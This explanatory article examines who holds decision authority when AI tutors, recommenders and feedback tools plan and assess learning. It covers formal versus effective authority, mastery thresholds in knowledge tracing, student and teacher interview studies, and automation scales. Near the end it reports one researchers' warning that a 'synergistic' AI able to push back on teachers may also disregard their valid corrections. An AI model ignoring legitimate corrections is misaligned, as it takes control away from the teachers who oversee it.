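# Who decides when AI plans, assesses or supports learning: how to tell whether humans keep authority

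## What does it mean to hold authority over a learning decision?

Decision authority in education is the power to settle a particular question about someone's learning, such as which exercise comes next, what grade an essay earns, or whether a pupil who is stuck gets a hint. Teachers, students and schools have long divided that power, and software now has a part in it. An AI tutor sets problems, checks answers, offers hints, and uses the student's past answers to estimate what they know. A recommender ranks courses, readings or exercises and shows the student the top ones. An automated feedback tool comments on a student's work and may propose a grade.

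Four parties can have a say in a learning decision: the student, the teacher, the institution (a school, a university, a ministry) and the AI system. The system comes with settings chosen by its vendor, such as how likely it must be that a student has learned something before the system moves on, and those settings stay in force until somebody changes them. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) describes this arrangement as layered. Institutions make policy, platforms turn the policy into screens and workflows, algorithms produce rankings and defaults, teachers approve or overrule, and students choose, comply, resist or defer within the options that remain. Families can also influence pace and goals. Even a small decision is seldom made by one party alone, so it helps to break the power to decide into the separate rights that make it up.

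### Four rights in one classroom decision

Suppose a ten-year-old has been practising division with an AI tutor. The tutor now estimates a 95 per cent probability that he has learned the skill. This is its mastery threshold, the probability at which it lets a student move on. It sends his teacher a message proposing to start him on fractions.

The tutor initiated the decision by raising the question. The teacher could have raised it too, and so could the pupil, if the software has a button for asking to move on. The right to initiate matters because a question that nobody raises is settled by default. A classmate whose estimate stays at 93 per cent keeps practising division, and the teacher never receives a message to approve or reject.

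To choose is to pick among the options, here fractions, decimals or another week of division. To veto is to stop a proposed action before it takes effect. If the teacher presses "not yet", the pupil never sees the fractions, but her veto does not decide what he does instead. The tutor probably carries on with division and may well propose fractions again tomorrow. To override is to replace the system's proposal or decision with another. The teacher does this if she assigns decimals instead, or if she finds on Thursday that the boy has not understood the work since Monday and moves him back.

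Different parties can hold these rights over the same decision. The tutor initiates, the teacher has the veto, the pupil picks between two fractions units, and the school overrides everyone by requiring the whole class to reach fractions by March. The vendor knows nothing about this boy, but it influenced when the message appears by choosing the 95 per cent.

Who initiates is harder to see with a conversational tutor. *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (Fan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) draws on an older distinction between leading a dialogue and leading the task it is about. A student who types every question may be leading only the dialogue.

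### Formal and effective authority

A right to veto can exist in the software's settings without making a difference to any pupil. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) addressed the same problem in firms by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions (called effective authority from here on). For example, shareholders have rights over a board of directors but barely control it, and executives may in turn control the board.

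Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks for projects and recommends one. The principal finds out for herself what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate finds out with probability *e*. Her best project would bring her *B*. The subordinate's favourite brings her only a fraction of that on average, α*B*, where α measures how far their interests agree. Investigating costs her *g*(*E*) in time and effort. Her expected payoff is

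*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

The first term covers the cases where she knows enough to pick her own project. The second covers the cases where she does not know enough but the subordinate does, so she approves what he recommends. He then has effective authority without formal authority.

Here the teacher is the principal and the tutor is the subordinate. If the tutor always has a proposal ready (*e* = 1) and the teacher works out for herself what the pupil needs in one case out of ten (*E* = 0.1), the tutor's proposal takes effect without her independent judgment in the other nine. A teacher who may reject every proposal but never examines one (*E* = 0) has complete formal authority and no effective authority, although the log shows her approval beside every decision.

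In the model, a principal who knows nothing about the alternatives is being sensible, not negligent, when she accepts her subordinate's proposal, because she would probably do worse by picking one herself. She investigates until the benefit of a little more investigation only just justifies the extra effort, a condition written as (1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*), where *E* is how much she investigates. The left-hand side shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed (higher *e*) or closer to her in aims (higher α). A better tutor therefore gives the teacher reason to check less, while a longer queue of proposals makes each one harder to check. Both lower *E*. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence by itself, because it can result from either an excellent tutor or an unread queue.

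Someone who doesn't examine proposals one by one can still influence them. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that an uninformed principal can sometimes extract information by refusing to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful option. Similarly, a teacher could refuse to approve any move to fractions unless two written solutions are attached. She would then have some influence even over cases she never opens. So would a teacher who sets the mastery threshold herself, because that one decision governs many others.

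Aghion and Tirole's model also covers a superior who need not approve a project in advance but can reverse it later at some loss to herself. She reverses it only when she would gain more than she would lose by doing so. By Thursday the boy has done four days of fractions, so moving him back would mean lost work and an awkward conversation. People who can only override a decision afterwards will therefore tend to correct serious mistakes and leave moderate ones in place.

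Some of this theory does not carry over to classrooms. One of its main arguments for giving subordinates formal authority is that people try harder when nobody can overrule them, which does not apply to software. The model also takes the degree of agreement, α, as given, whereas a teacher usually has to guess how closely the AI tutor's target (finished units, say) matches what she wants for the pupil. If she overestimates the match, she will check too little, and the model's conclusion that rubber-stamping is sensible will no longer apply.

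### What people mistake for authority

Engagement is the most common stand-in for learner agency because platforms already record it. But a pupil can solve forty problems in an evening and decide only to keep going, if an algorithm selects every problem. Conversely, Borchers and colleagues note that a student who puts off an assignment may be acting strategically, and that this can benefit some students. They searched the proceedings of Learning at Scale, a conference on large educational platforms, for work on learner agency and related terms. None of the ten studies they found measured agency as a construct in its own right.

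The number of choices is easier to mistake for authority. Drawing on the psychologist Garvin Brod's 2026 article *Agency does not equal choice*, Borchers and colleagues divide agency into control (who can initiate, veto or override) and decision-making (who chooses among the options, and with what information). A menu provides part of decision-making but may provide no control. If the boy can choose from twelve fractions games but cannot decline fractions or tell how the games differ, he has many choices and almost no authority. A classmate who gets a single proposal, understands it and can refuse it has more authority, provided the refusal has an effect. For Fan and colleagues, agency includes being able to reject a recommendation and have the system adjust the tasks or feedback that follow.

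Combining a system's features into one score can hide which decisions students control. *Who Decides?* (Schaffter and Bounekkar, 2026) rates 30 digital learning systems on four points: who selects the next activity, how many activities are on offer (one, a few, or a free choice), who sets the goal, and whether the learner may interrupt. It scales each from 0 to 1 and takes the plain average as the system's "agency". Two imaginary platforms could both score 0.5 while giving students quite different rights. On the first, students pick freely from a large catalogue, but the system sets the goal and they may not break off an activity. On the second, students set the goal and may stop when they like, but the system gives them one activity at a time. Widening the menu from one item to a free choice adds 0.25, as much as gaining the right to stop. The ratings are also based on public documentation,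 so they describe formal authority at best, and they don't account for a teacher's veto.

Someone also decides how much choice a learner gets. In a 2023 paper on educational technology for children, Brod and Kucirkova proposed a loop in which the software adapts the level of agency it gives each child, to balance free choice of content against assigning the best content. Schaffter and Bounekkar sketch a similar algorithm, in which a learner whose running agency score falls below a threshold is offered only one option, and failing a test after studying for it lowers the score. Such designs may be justified. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), a paper on the research agenda for AI in education, notes that research does not support unlimited agency as the ideal for learning. But when the software sets how much choice a learner gets, the learner does not hold authority over that decision.

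Self-regulated learning consists of setting goals, monitoring progress, selecting strategies and evaluating results. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) distinguishes these processes from agency, which it treats as the capacity to act intentionally and make informed choices. A student can carry out all of these processes on someone else's orders. Fan and colleagues studied a tool that comes close to this, a browser extension called ChatWise that adds reflective feedback to a student's exchanges with ChatGPT. In a design workshop, 18 students used it for programming and academic writing. The researchers identified tensions in the students' reflections and designs, including one between the system's adaptation and the user's control. An AI meant to protect students' agency by making them reflect can reduce it by controlling when and how they reflect.

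Feeling in control is also different from having authority. Surveys measure perceived control and log files record behaviour, and Borchers and colleagues warn that the two may not agree. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* describes how a tool might feel empowering while the real source of the action shifts from the learner to the tool. The feeling still matters for motivation, but it is weak evidence about who made the decision.

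Finally, the human in the loop is the person whom a procedure places between the system's output and its effect. *Fostering Human Agency in Age of AI* (Viberg, Poquet and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from Sterz and colleagues. The person needs causal power (some way to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk), control over her own conduct, and fitting intentions (the motivation to do the job properly). The fractions teacher with a working reject button meets the first condition. Whether she meets the second depends on whether she can see the boy's answers or only "95%". The other two depend on things like the time of day and how many messages are waiting. The law has its own tests for such people, which may differ from these conditions.

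### Rival accounts of agency

Much of the research on these questions uses the word "agency", but researchers disagree about what it means. *Generative AI, Cognitive Offloading, and Learner Agency in Higher Education*, a 2026 review of 123 studies, found several overlapping conceptions of it but no consensus. The most common treats agency as a student's capacity to act intentionally, regulate goals and strategies, and judge what the AI produces.

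On that account, the evidence lies in the person. Code (2020), in *Agency for Learning*, developed a questionnaire that covers intentionality, forethought, self-regulation and self-efficacy (belief in one's own ability to succeed). Such a questionnaire can show whether pupils are able to plan and decide, but it is much less suited to showing whether anyone lets them. A pupil who judges his own readiness well could give the same answers before and after his school installs tutoring software with a sequence that pupils can't change.

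The rival account locates agency in the relations between people, tools and institutions. Code's later blog series, *Reclaiming Agency in a Postdigital Age*, leans towards this view, describing agency as negotiation with systems, interfaces, data models and norms. On this account, evidence of agency has to come from interactions. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) looks for it in how participants introduce, challenge, elaborate, integrate and regulate ideas in conversation. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out unspoken reflection and longer-term intentions. The account also makes responsibility difficult to assign, because if agency belongs to the whole arrangement, it is hard to say that the teacher has lost any, or to whom.

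Both accounts appear in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop that brought researchers from several disciplines to Marbach Castle in Germany in June 2025. It defines human agency as a capacity to act intentionally, make informed choices, exert meaningful control and influence events. It then gives four sources of agency, each of which calls for different evidence. For human oversight, the evidence would be whether people can intervene. For complementarity, the idea that AI should add to human abilities rather than replace them, it would be how people and AI divide the work. For AI competencies, it would be whether students and teachers know when to trust an output and when to challenge it. Relational emergence, the distributed view, requires studying the whole setting, including people the software doesn't register.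 The report's example is parents, whose agency might shrink if an AI takes over helping with homework.

The workshop report gathers expert opinion and has no measurements of its own that could settle the question. Its participants agreed that oversight is necessary but not sufficient, and they warned that too much monitoring or too rigid a framework can itself constrain people. The report also says that automating some tasks without human oversight could increase agency. If software writes the feedback, for example, a teacher might spend the hours saved helping students use it. She would have less agency if we measured it by how many outputs she reviews, but more under the workshop's definition, provided that she does spend the hours that way and made that decision herself.

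Borchers and colleagues define agency more narrowly in their Agency Allocation Framework, a scheme for describing who decides what. For them, agency is the place where authority over a learning decision resides. They treat logged actions as evidence of how people handle a decision, not as a direct measure of what they intend. This makes it possible to check a claim about authority decision by decision. In the fractions case, one would ask whether the boy could refuse, whether the teacher looked, and what the tutor did after either of them said no. But the answers would not show whether a ten-year-old is ready to make the decision well, which is what the individual account was designed to assess.

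## Which decisions do AI learning tools take, and which do people want to keep?

Seven decisions are common in AI tutors, recommenders and feedback tools: which task comes next, whether the student has mastered a skill, whether to give a hint, whether to reply with a question or an explanation, which courses to rank first, what score to propose, and which students to flag to a teacher. For most of these, the software computes an estimate from data and then applies a rule to it. The rule contains a goal and often a cut-off, and somebody had to pick both.

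### What the software computes

An AI tutor chooses the next task using an estimate of which skills the student has. Knowledge tracing models make this estimate from the student's right and wrong answers, and the tutor then selects a problem that exercises the missing skills. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025) describes algorithms that select problems based on how much of each problem the student already knows and how well it isolates the skills she lacks. It also studies a tutor that completes mastered steps for the student to save her the repetition. Another approach picks the exercise that she has closest to an 80 per cent chance of getting right. The same estimate can therefore lead to different problems, depending on whether the designers chose to save time or to keep success near 80 per cent, and the student doesn't see that choice.

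Declaring mastery means turning the evidence about a student into a yes or a no. Some large platforms count correct answers in a row or take the success rate over the last few attempts. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, point out problems with both. One typo breaks a run of correct answers, and a success rate of 50 per cent doesn't distinguish a student who alternated between right and wrong from one who missed the first three questions and then got three right, although the second pattern looks much more like learning. Other platforms compare a knowledge tracing estimate with a mastery threshold.

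A hint may appear because the student pressed a button or because the software counted several wrong attempts in a row. In the second case, the designer has decided how many wrong attempts mean the student is stuck. Designers can also make the software withhold hints until the student has tried the problem, on the theory that she will learn more by struggling for a while.

A chat tutor built on a large language model (software trained to generate text) also has to choose between asking a question and explaining, and it may do so without an explicit estimate of what the student knows. How often it asks depends on its training by the AI company and on standing instructions from the education vendor, such as never to give the full solution, so the two companies set the tutor's goal between them. A student can ask for an explanation, but the vendor's instructions may prevent the tutor from giving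 one.

A recommender might rank courses by the student's predicted chance of enrolling, finishing, or getting a good grade, based on the records of similar students. These rankings can be quite different. A hard statistics course that most economics students take would rank high for an economics student on predicted enrolment but low on predicted grade. Whoever chooses the outcome to predict therefore decides what kind of advice the student gets.

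Scoring software can learn from essays that people have already marked and predict the mark those people would have given. A language model can instead score an essay using the marking criteria. A teacher, department or exam board sets the goal by writing the criteria, but software trained on old marks also reproduces the markers' habits, including any they would not defend. Whether anyone reviews the proposed score is a separate decision.

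The software flags students by estimating a risk, such as failing a course, from records like grades, attendance and logins. It alerts someone when the risk passes a cut-off. A sensible cut-off depends on how much help is available. A school with one counsellor might choose one that produces twenty names a week rather than two hundred. A student slightly below the cut-off gets no call, just as the tutor sent no message about the pupil at 93 per cent.

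### Two correct answers

Mastery is the easiest of these decisions to follow in full, because a widely used method takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced what is now called Bayesian knowledge tracing. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and that the tutor can only infer which from her answers. Four numbers go into it:

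- *p*, the current probability that she knows the skill
- *G*, the probability that she guesses correctly without knowing it
- *S*, the probability that she slips and answers wrongly despite knowing it
- *T*, the learning rate, which is the probability that she goes from not knowing the skill to knowing it at each question

Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, give the update formulas, which also allow for forgetting. The classic version leaves forgetting out. After a correct answer, the probability that she knew the skill becomes

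*q* = *p*(1 − *S*) / [*p*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *p*)*G*].

The numerator is the chance that she knew the skill and answered correctly. The denominator adds the chance that she guessed. After a wrong answer the formula is

*q* = *pS* / [*pS* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *G*)].

Either way, the tutor then allows for the possibility that she has just learned the skill:

new *p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*T*.

Suppose a student starts at *p* = 0.40, with a guess probability of 0.20, a slip probability of 0.10 and a learning rate of 0.15. She answers the first question correctly. The probability that she knew the skill and answered correctly is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the probability that she didn't know it and guessed correctly is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12, so *q* is 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. After allowing for learning, her new probability is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79. A second correct answer gives *q* = 0.943 and a new probability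 of 0.952.

After two correct answers, the student moves on if the mastery threshold is 0.95, but gets a third question if it is 0.98. Answering that question correctly would raise the estimate of her mastery to 0.991, and she would move on. But the model's estimated chance of her getting it wrong is 13 per cent, and a wrong answer would lower the estimate to 0.755. She would then need two more correct answers (0.943, then 0.989), making five questions in all instead of two. Because only the threshold differs between the two cases, whoever sets it shares in the decision about when she moves on, along with any teacher who can move her on regardless.

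The other settings also affect the result. Her second correct answer raises her estimate only to 0.943, and the allowance for learning then takes it past 0.95. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to their own data, they capped the learning rate at 0.10. At that rate she would finish on 0.945 and keep practising. Analysts usually estimate these settings from earlier students' answers, but Pradhan and colleagues note that different sets of values may fit the same answers equally well. Most software for fitting the model also returns single values with no margin of error. A tutor will therefore treat 0.952 as mastery and 0.945 as non-mastery even if the data are not precise enough to separate them.

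### What a threshold is for

The 0.95 criterion goes back to Corbett and Anderson, and later systems have also used 0.8, 0.9 or a separate threshold for each topic. The best threshold depends on the goal. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work that used simulated students to find the thresholds at which a system would declare mastery as close as possible to the moment the student learned the skill. These ranged from 0.9 to 0.97, depending on the skill. This approach is reasonable if the aim is to avoid over-practice, which by one estimate can take up 58 per cent of practice in a poorly tuned system.

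Zhang and colleagues asked instead how well students do in the next lesson. They analysed records of 543 students using Rori, a WhatsApp mathematics tutor with users in seven African countries. Students who finished a lesson at 0.98 or above got 83 per cent of the next lesson's questions right, compared with 69 per cent for those who finished between 0.95 and 0.98. The gap shrinks to about 4 percentage points in a statistical model that allows for differences between students and between problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that 0.98 may be the better threshold, and that much of what people call over-practice may be useful. But the remaining gap is a correlation, and Rori wasn't keeping anyone in a lesson at the time, since students chose their own topics and could switch whenever they liked.

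Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, because they assigned thresholds at random. They work for McGraw Hill ALEKS, which makes the tutor they tested. According to the summary in Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, the stricter threshold improved retention modestly, and the effect varied across students and subjects.

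Meng and colleagues found that the same threshold can have very different effects under different knowledge tracing models. They ran six models on four public datasets and counted how often a student's practice on a skill reached each of 12 thresholds. On data from American middle-school mathematics, 89 per cent of these practice sequences reached the 0.80 threshold under Bayesian knowledge tracing, compared with 11 per cent under Deep Knowledge Tracing, which uses a neural network.

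This is partly because the neural networks estimate the chance that the next answer will be correct, not the chance that the student knows the skill. For the student in the worked example, the chance of a correct answer is 0.87 when her probability of knowing the skill is 0.952. It can never exceed 0.90, because even students who know the skill answer incorrectly one time in ten. If a vendor replaced the old model with an accurate neural network and left the threshold at 0.95, nobody practising that skill would ever move on.

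The difference ran the other way on data from a university database course. Every sequence passed the 0.80 threshold under all four neural networks, but only two-thirds passed under Bayesian knowledge tracing. Bayesian knowledge tracing was little better than chance at predicting the next answer on any of the four datasets, so its poor fit may explain some of this difference.

Meng and colleagues also wrote down the trade-off that a threshold settles. They gave each threshold a score,

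*U* = *H* − *aN* − *c*(1 − *C*),

where *H* is the share of correct answers among the first five after moving on, *N* is the number of attempts needed to get there (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and *C* is the share of sequences that reach the threshold at all. The weights *a* and *c* state how much somebody minds extra practice and how much they mind students not advancing. The researchers tried 30 combinations. In nine of them, the best threshold for both kinds of model was 0.50, the lowest they tested. In seven others, the neural networks did best with an average threshold of 0.90 or more.

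Student records can supply *H*, *N* and *C*, but someone has to choose *a* and *c*. A teacher with a bored pupil might choose differently from a mathematics department that blames later failures on weak division. The choice also affects some students more than others. In the most unequal case, students with the strongest earlier records reached the threshold 3.26 times as often as those with the weakest. Some inequality is expected, because a mastery rule is meant to hold back students who know less. But Meng and colleagues found that stricter thresholds did not reliably narrow the later gap in performance. They used existing records, so they could not test whether the extra practice itself helped.

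### Four areas of control

A student might be happy for an AI tutor to choose her exercises but object strongly to it reporting her mistakes. A single scale from "the software decides" to "the student decides" cannot record that difference. Vincoli, Scholz and Nagashima (2025), in *Multidimensional student agency in learning with AI*, therefore proposed four areas of student agency: content, feedback and help, data, and co-orchestration, which concerns how students work together. A later interview study by the same researchers, *I Think I Would Rather Decide What to Do* (2026), illustrates each area with one situation in which the student has more control and one in which the AI system does.

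| Area | More student control | More AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The student chooses problems she has already practised | The system assigns a difficult problem based on its estimate of her mastery |
| Help and feedback | She asks for a hint when she wants one | The system gives feedback after several wrong attempts in a row |
| Data sharing | She chooses not to share her learning data with her teacher | The system sends the data to her teacher without telling her |
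| Co-orchestration | She picks a partner for a group task | The system forms groups based on performance |

Choosing tasks, declaring mastery and ranking courses belong under content. Giving hints and choosing whether to ask or explain belong under help. Flagging a student involves both help and data, because the teacher may learn something from the alert that the student wanted to keep private. Proposed scores have no obvious place in the scheme. The scheme also describes control as a balance between student and system, but when a teacher forms the groups herself, neither the student nor the system makes that decision.

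### What students and teachers want to keep

In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 school students, aged 12 to 18, and 15 teachers in Germany about what they wanted in each of the four areas. The teachers had no known connection to the students. Each person saw eight storyboards, two for each area, with the student in full control in one and the AI in full control in the other. Every story had a good and a bad ending. In one story, an AI system puts a student in a group with two classmates. Either they work together better than she expected, or she asks for a change and the teacher cannot make one. The researchers then matched students' and teachers' comments on the same topic, which gave 55 pairs of similar or contrasting views.

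Neither students nor teachers fully trusted an AI system to judge what a student knows, and both doubted that it could detect friendships or moods. Both wanted people to be able to step in. One teacher said she would need to change a task if it turned out harder for a child than expected. Both groups thought students should have some choice over their work, and that some would use it to pick easy tasks. One 16-year-old said they would welcome easier tasks on a day when they didn't want to do anything. Both groups saw AI as a useful addition to a teacher's help, especially for students too shy to ask in front of the class, but not as a replacement for it.

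Students and teachers differed most clearly on trust. Students said they trusted their teachers more than AI, but many teachers thought students would accept a computer's decision more readily because they suspect teachers of hidden motives, such as separating troublemakers when forming groups. The researchers suggest that teachers who misread their students this way may step in less often than the students would like.

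Students and teachers also differed over data. Students wanted to control who saw their records, and were mostly willing to share them with their own teacher but not with parents or classmates. Teachers wanted access and were generally reluctant to let students refuse. One teacher expected the weakest students to withhold their data, which would leave the teacher with an overview of only the good ones. Another thought students might work under less pressure if they did not know the system would notify their teacher. For group work, students cared about being with people they got along with, while teachers also worried about members who would contribute nothing.

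The later study by Vincoli and colleagues covers only students' views. It appears to use the same 16 interviews, since the ages, school years and number of coded remarks all match, so it does not count as independent confirmation. Students most wanted to keep control of their data, which one of them said "is what I am". They were more willing to give up decisions about content. They disagreed about decisions on help, and several wanted the teacher to have the final say whatever the AI recommended.

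The two papers give different interpretations of some of the same evidence. Both quote a 12-year-old who could imagine many students picking the easier way to get more free time. Nagashima and colleagues take such remarks to show that students want guidance from human teachers, while Vincoli and colleagues take them to mean that students would trust either a teacher or an AI system to choose. The difference matters a great deal for who should have authority over content, but 16 interviews are too few to settle which interpretation is right.

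### A survey of 287 teachers

*GenAI as a frenemy in teaching* (Dai, Ni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 287 teachers in 27 countries and regions. About nine in ten were lecturers or professors, so the results are weak evidence about schools. The survey used ChatGPT as its example of generative AI and showed respondents a six-level scale, from teaching by the teacher alone to full automation. 130 teachers placed generative AI at "teacher assistance" and 94 at "partial automation", where the AI handles particular tasks while the teacher monitors it. Only one chose full automation.

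Dai and colleagues conclude that teachers see generative AI as semi-autonomous and prefer to keep full control of their teaching. The ratings support only the first claim, because teachers rated how autonomous they perceived the AI to be. A lecturer who chose "partial automation" might have wanted more or less of it. The written comments give some support for the second claim, since many teachers described ChatGPT as an assistant or an aid. But teachers also listed grading among the repetitive tasks it was useful for, so at least some were willing to hand over part of a decision that matters a lot to students.

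Teachers who rated ChatGPT as more autonomous tended to find it more useful, and those who found it useful were more willing to adopt it. Apart from this indirect link, the autonomy rating had no significant link with willingness to adopt. The answers date from September 2023 to May 2024 and concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were much weaker than current models, so teachers' views of what ChatGPT can do may well have changed since.

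### How far stated preferences can be trusted

The German interviews mostly concern situations the participants had never been in. Few students or teachers there had used an AI tutor in class, so the researchers used storyboards. They deliberately made the stories extreme because they expected students to say little about neutral scenes. But a story in which the teacher can't change a bad grouping is likely to lead participants to say that teachers should be able to. When matching students' views with teachers' remarks, the researchers also dropped any student view that had no counterpart, so concerns that only students raised could be missing from the comparison.

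People may also say they want to keep decisions that they would rarely make in practice. A teacher who insists on being able to override an AI tutor may seldom do so once she has thirty pupils and the tutor works, and a student who wants to choose her own exercises may get tired of choosing them.

People can also ask to keep only the decisions they know about. The content storyboards that Vincoli and colleagues describe as examples are about who picks the homework. A teacher could respond to them and insist on the right to change any assignment without ever learning that the tutor has a mastery threshold or that someone set it at 0.95.

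## How can the right to initiate, veto or override be specified?

A teacher who wants to keep authority over a decision has to specify what that authority includes. She may want the AI tutor to wait for her approval, to give her time to object, or just to let her correct its mistakes afterwards. Engineers already described such arrangements in the 1970s, using scales that run from a person doing the whole job to a machine doing it.

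### Scales of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale of how people and computers share decisions in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the lowest levels, a person decides, and the computer may list the options or suggest one. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it carries the action out unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without waiting, and the levels differ mainly in whether it informs the person. It always does so at level 7, does so on request at level 8, and does so at levels 9 and 10 only if its program determines that it should.

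Levels 5 and 6 both give the person a veto. At level 7 she learns of the action only after it has happened, so she can at best override it, and at level 8 she must also think to ask. The scale does not record who first raised the question.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A machine can take over each function to a different degree. A tutoring system might log every answer and estimate mastery with no human help, wait for a teacher to decide what to do about fractions, then load the new exercises by itself. Automation is then high for three of the functions and much lower for selecting the decision.

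For military systems in which a few people supervise many robotic vehicles, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommended a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, but treated decision-making separately. Whether the same rule is safe for schools depends on what the teacher can still see after the analysis. If her screen shows "95%, ready for fractions" and none of the pupil's work, the system has already made most of the decision.

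Inge Molenaar, who studies learning technology, adapted the car industry's levels of driving automation to classrooms in the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021). Her labels match those on the scale that Dai and colleagues showed their 287 teachers. There are six levels:

- Level 0: the teacher controls everything.
- Level 1, teacher assistance: software supplies materials and a dashboard, and the teacher decides.
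- Level 2, partial automation: the teacher hands over particular tasks, such as choosing problems, and monitors the software throughout. Molenaar's example is Snappet, which selects problems to suit each student.
- Level 3, conditional automation: the software takes on more tasks and calls the teacher when it needs her. Cognitive Tutor, which picks problems and comments on every step of the solution, is the example.
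- Level 4, high automation: the software runs all the learning within one subject, and the teacher need not watch.
- Level 5, full automation: it does so in every subject.

The levels cover monitoring as well as control, so they are more informative than a plain division of labour. But they record only the teacher's control. Molenaar places MathSpring, a mathematics tutor that guides students in selecting their own learning goals, at level 4. A tutor that gave students no say in their goals would get the same level if it needed the teacher just as rarely.

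*Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cukurova, Suraworachet and colleagues, 2025) classifies teacher-AI teaming by what the two exchange. In transactional teaming, the teacher makes a request and the system fulfils it, for example by translating a text. In situational teaming, the system reports on the class and the teacher acts. In operational teaming, the teacher sets goals or parameters and the system works towards them. In praxical teaming, the teacher corrects the system's output and the system adapts to the corrections over time. In synergistic teaming, the system also responds with counterarguments, and the two negotiate until they agree.

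The researchers reviewed 103 studies of AI tools for teachers, about 40 of which used generative AI. They placed 14 per cent of the generative AI studies at the transactional level, 23 per cent at the situational, 67 per cent at the operational, 2 per cent at the praxical and none at the synergistic. The shares add up to 106 per cent, perhaps because some tools fitted more than one level.

Cukurova and colleagues write that the five levels need not form a strict hierarchy and that a higher level does not guarantee better teaching, though they also suggest that schools upgrade transactional tools. *Reclaiming Epistemic Agency* (2026) is less careful. It treats the levels as a ladder and warns that teachers who cannot move from transactional to synergistic work with AI will suffer cognitive atrophy and deprofessionalise their own occupation. It is hard to require teachers to reach the top level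 when none of the reviewed tools had reached it.

The order of the levels can even mislead readers about decision authority. In transactional teaming, the system acts only when the teacher asks it to. In synergistic teaming, the teacher and the system have equal autonomy, and the description ends when they reach a consensus. It gives no rule for disagreements, so a school that bought such a tool would still have to specify whose decision stands. Cukurova and colleagues do warn that a model that can resist a teacher may also disregard valid corrections.

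### One level for a whole product

Suppose an AI mathematics tutor picks each problem without approval (roughly level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), starts a new unit only when the teacher approves (level 5), releases test scores on Friday unless she objects (level 6), and suggests which pupils she should sit with (level 3). The vendor could advertise the product as level 5, "teacher-approved". That would be accurate for new units, but pupils would spend most of each lesson on problems that no teacher had approved.

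The level also depends on whose control is being rated. If a pupil can skip a problem before starting it, the choice of problem is level 6 for the pupil and level 7 for the teacher. Sheridan and Verplank considered one operator and one machine, so a single number could describe the relation between them, but it can't when a pupil, a teacher and a school are involved.

### A student stuck on a problem

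Borchers and colleagues start from one decision at a time instead of assigning one level to a whole product. They work through the five steps of their Agency Allocation Framework using the example of a student who gets stuck while using an online tutor.

Step 1 is to specify the decision, which here is how the student proceeds when she runs into difficulty. The tutor lets her request a hint, try again, ask a question if there is a chat window, wait for the tutor to step in, or give up. She could also ask a teacher or a parent, open a textbook or take a break, though the screen shows none of these options. Borchers and colleagues chose this decision because it recurs often. Small differences in how the tutor handles it can add up to a habit of relying on help or of managing without it.

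Step 2 is to identify who takes part and what authority each has. The student initiates by asking for help. The tutoring system controls when hints are available, how many attempts she gets and whether help arrives unasked. If it is built on a language model, it may also determine whether she receives a question or an explanation. Teachers and institutions can restrict the use of help. Attributing the outcome to "student choice" would omit most of these controls.

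Step 3 is to describe the choice architecture: the defaults, the visible options, the timing and the effort each option takes. If hints open automatically after several errors, the design favours accepting help, because the learner has to act to avoid it. If she must press a button to get a hint, more of the decision remains hers. A researcher would record whether she can refuse or postpone a hint, and how prominent the hint button is compared with the button for trying again.

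Step 4 covers evidence and accountability. The log records hint requests, errors, response times and turns in the conversation, but not whether the learner found a hint intrusive or felt free to refuse it. If she asks for thirty hints in an evening, she may be extracting answers to finish the work, the hints may be working as intended, or the tutor may have been so directive that she no longer tries alone. The framework doesn't determine which explanation is right, so researchers have to list the plausible ones, say how they could test each, and say who would be responsible under each. For example, the learner is partly responsible if she is extracting answers, but the designers bear considerably more responsibility if the tutor trained her to depend on it.

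Step 5 is to set the evaluation horizon, the period over which the effects count. Automatic hints may look excellent over a single problem, because the learner makes fewer errors and finishes, but after a year she may have had little practice in judging when she needs help. A study that ends with the problem can't show whether the hints are a scaffold that later returns this decision to her or a permanent substitute for her judgement.

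Borchers and colleagues compare these steps to preregistration, where researchers commit to their hypotheses and methods before they see the data. The comparison is apt because the main benefit is that nobody can decide afterwards that thirty hints were a sign of agency. The steps can be done in a different order, and people who design a tutor with teachers may revise the decision in step 1 after learning in step 2 who cares about it.

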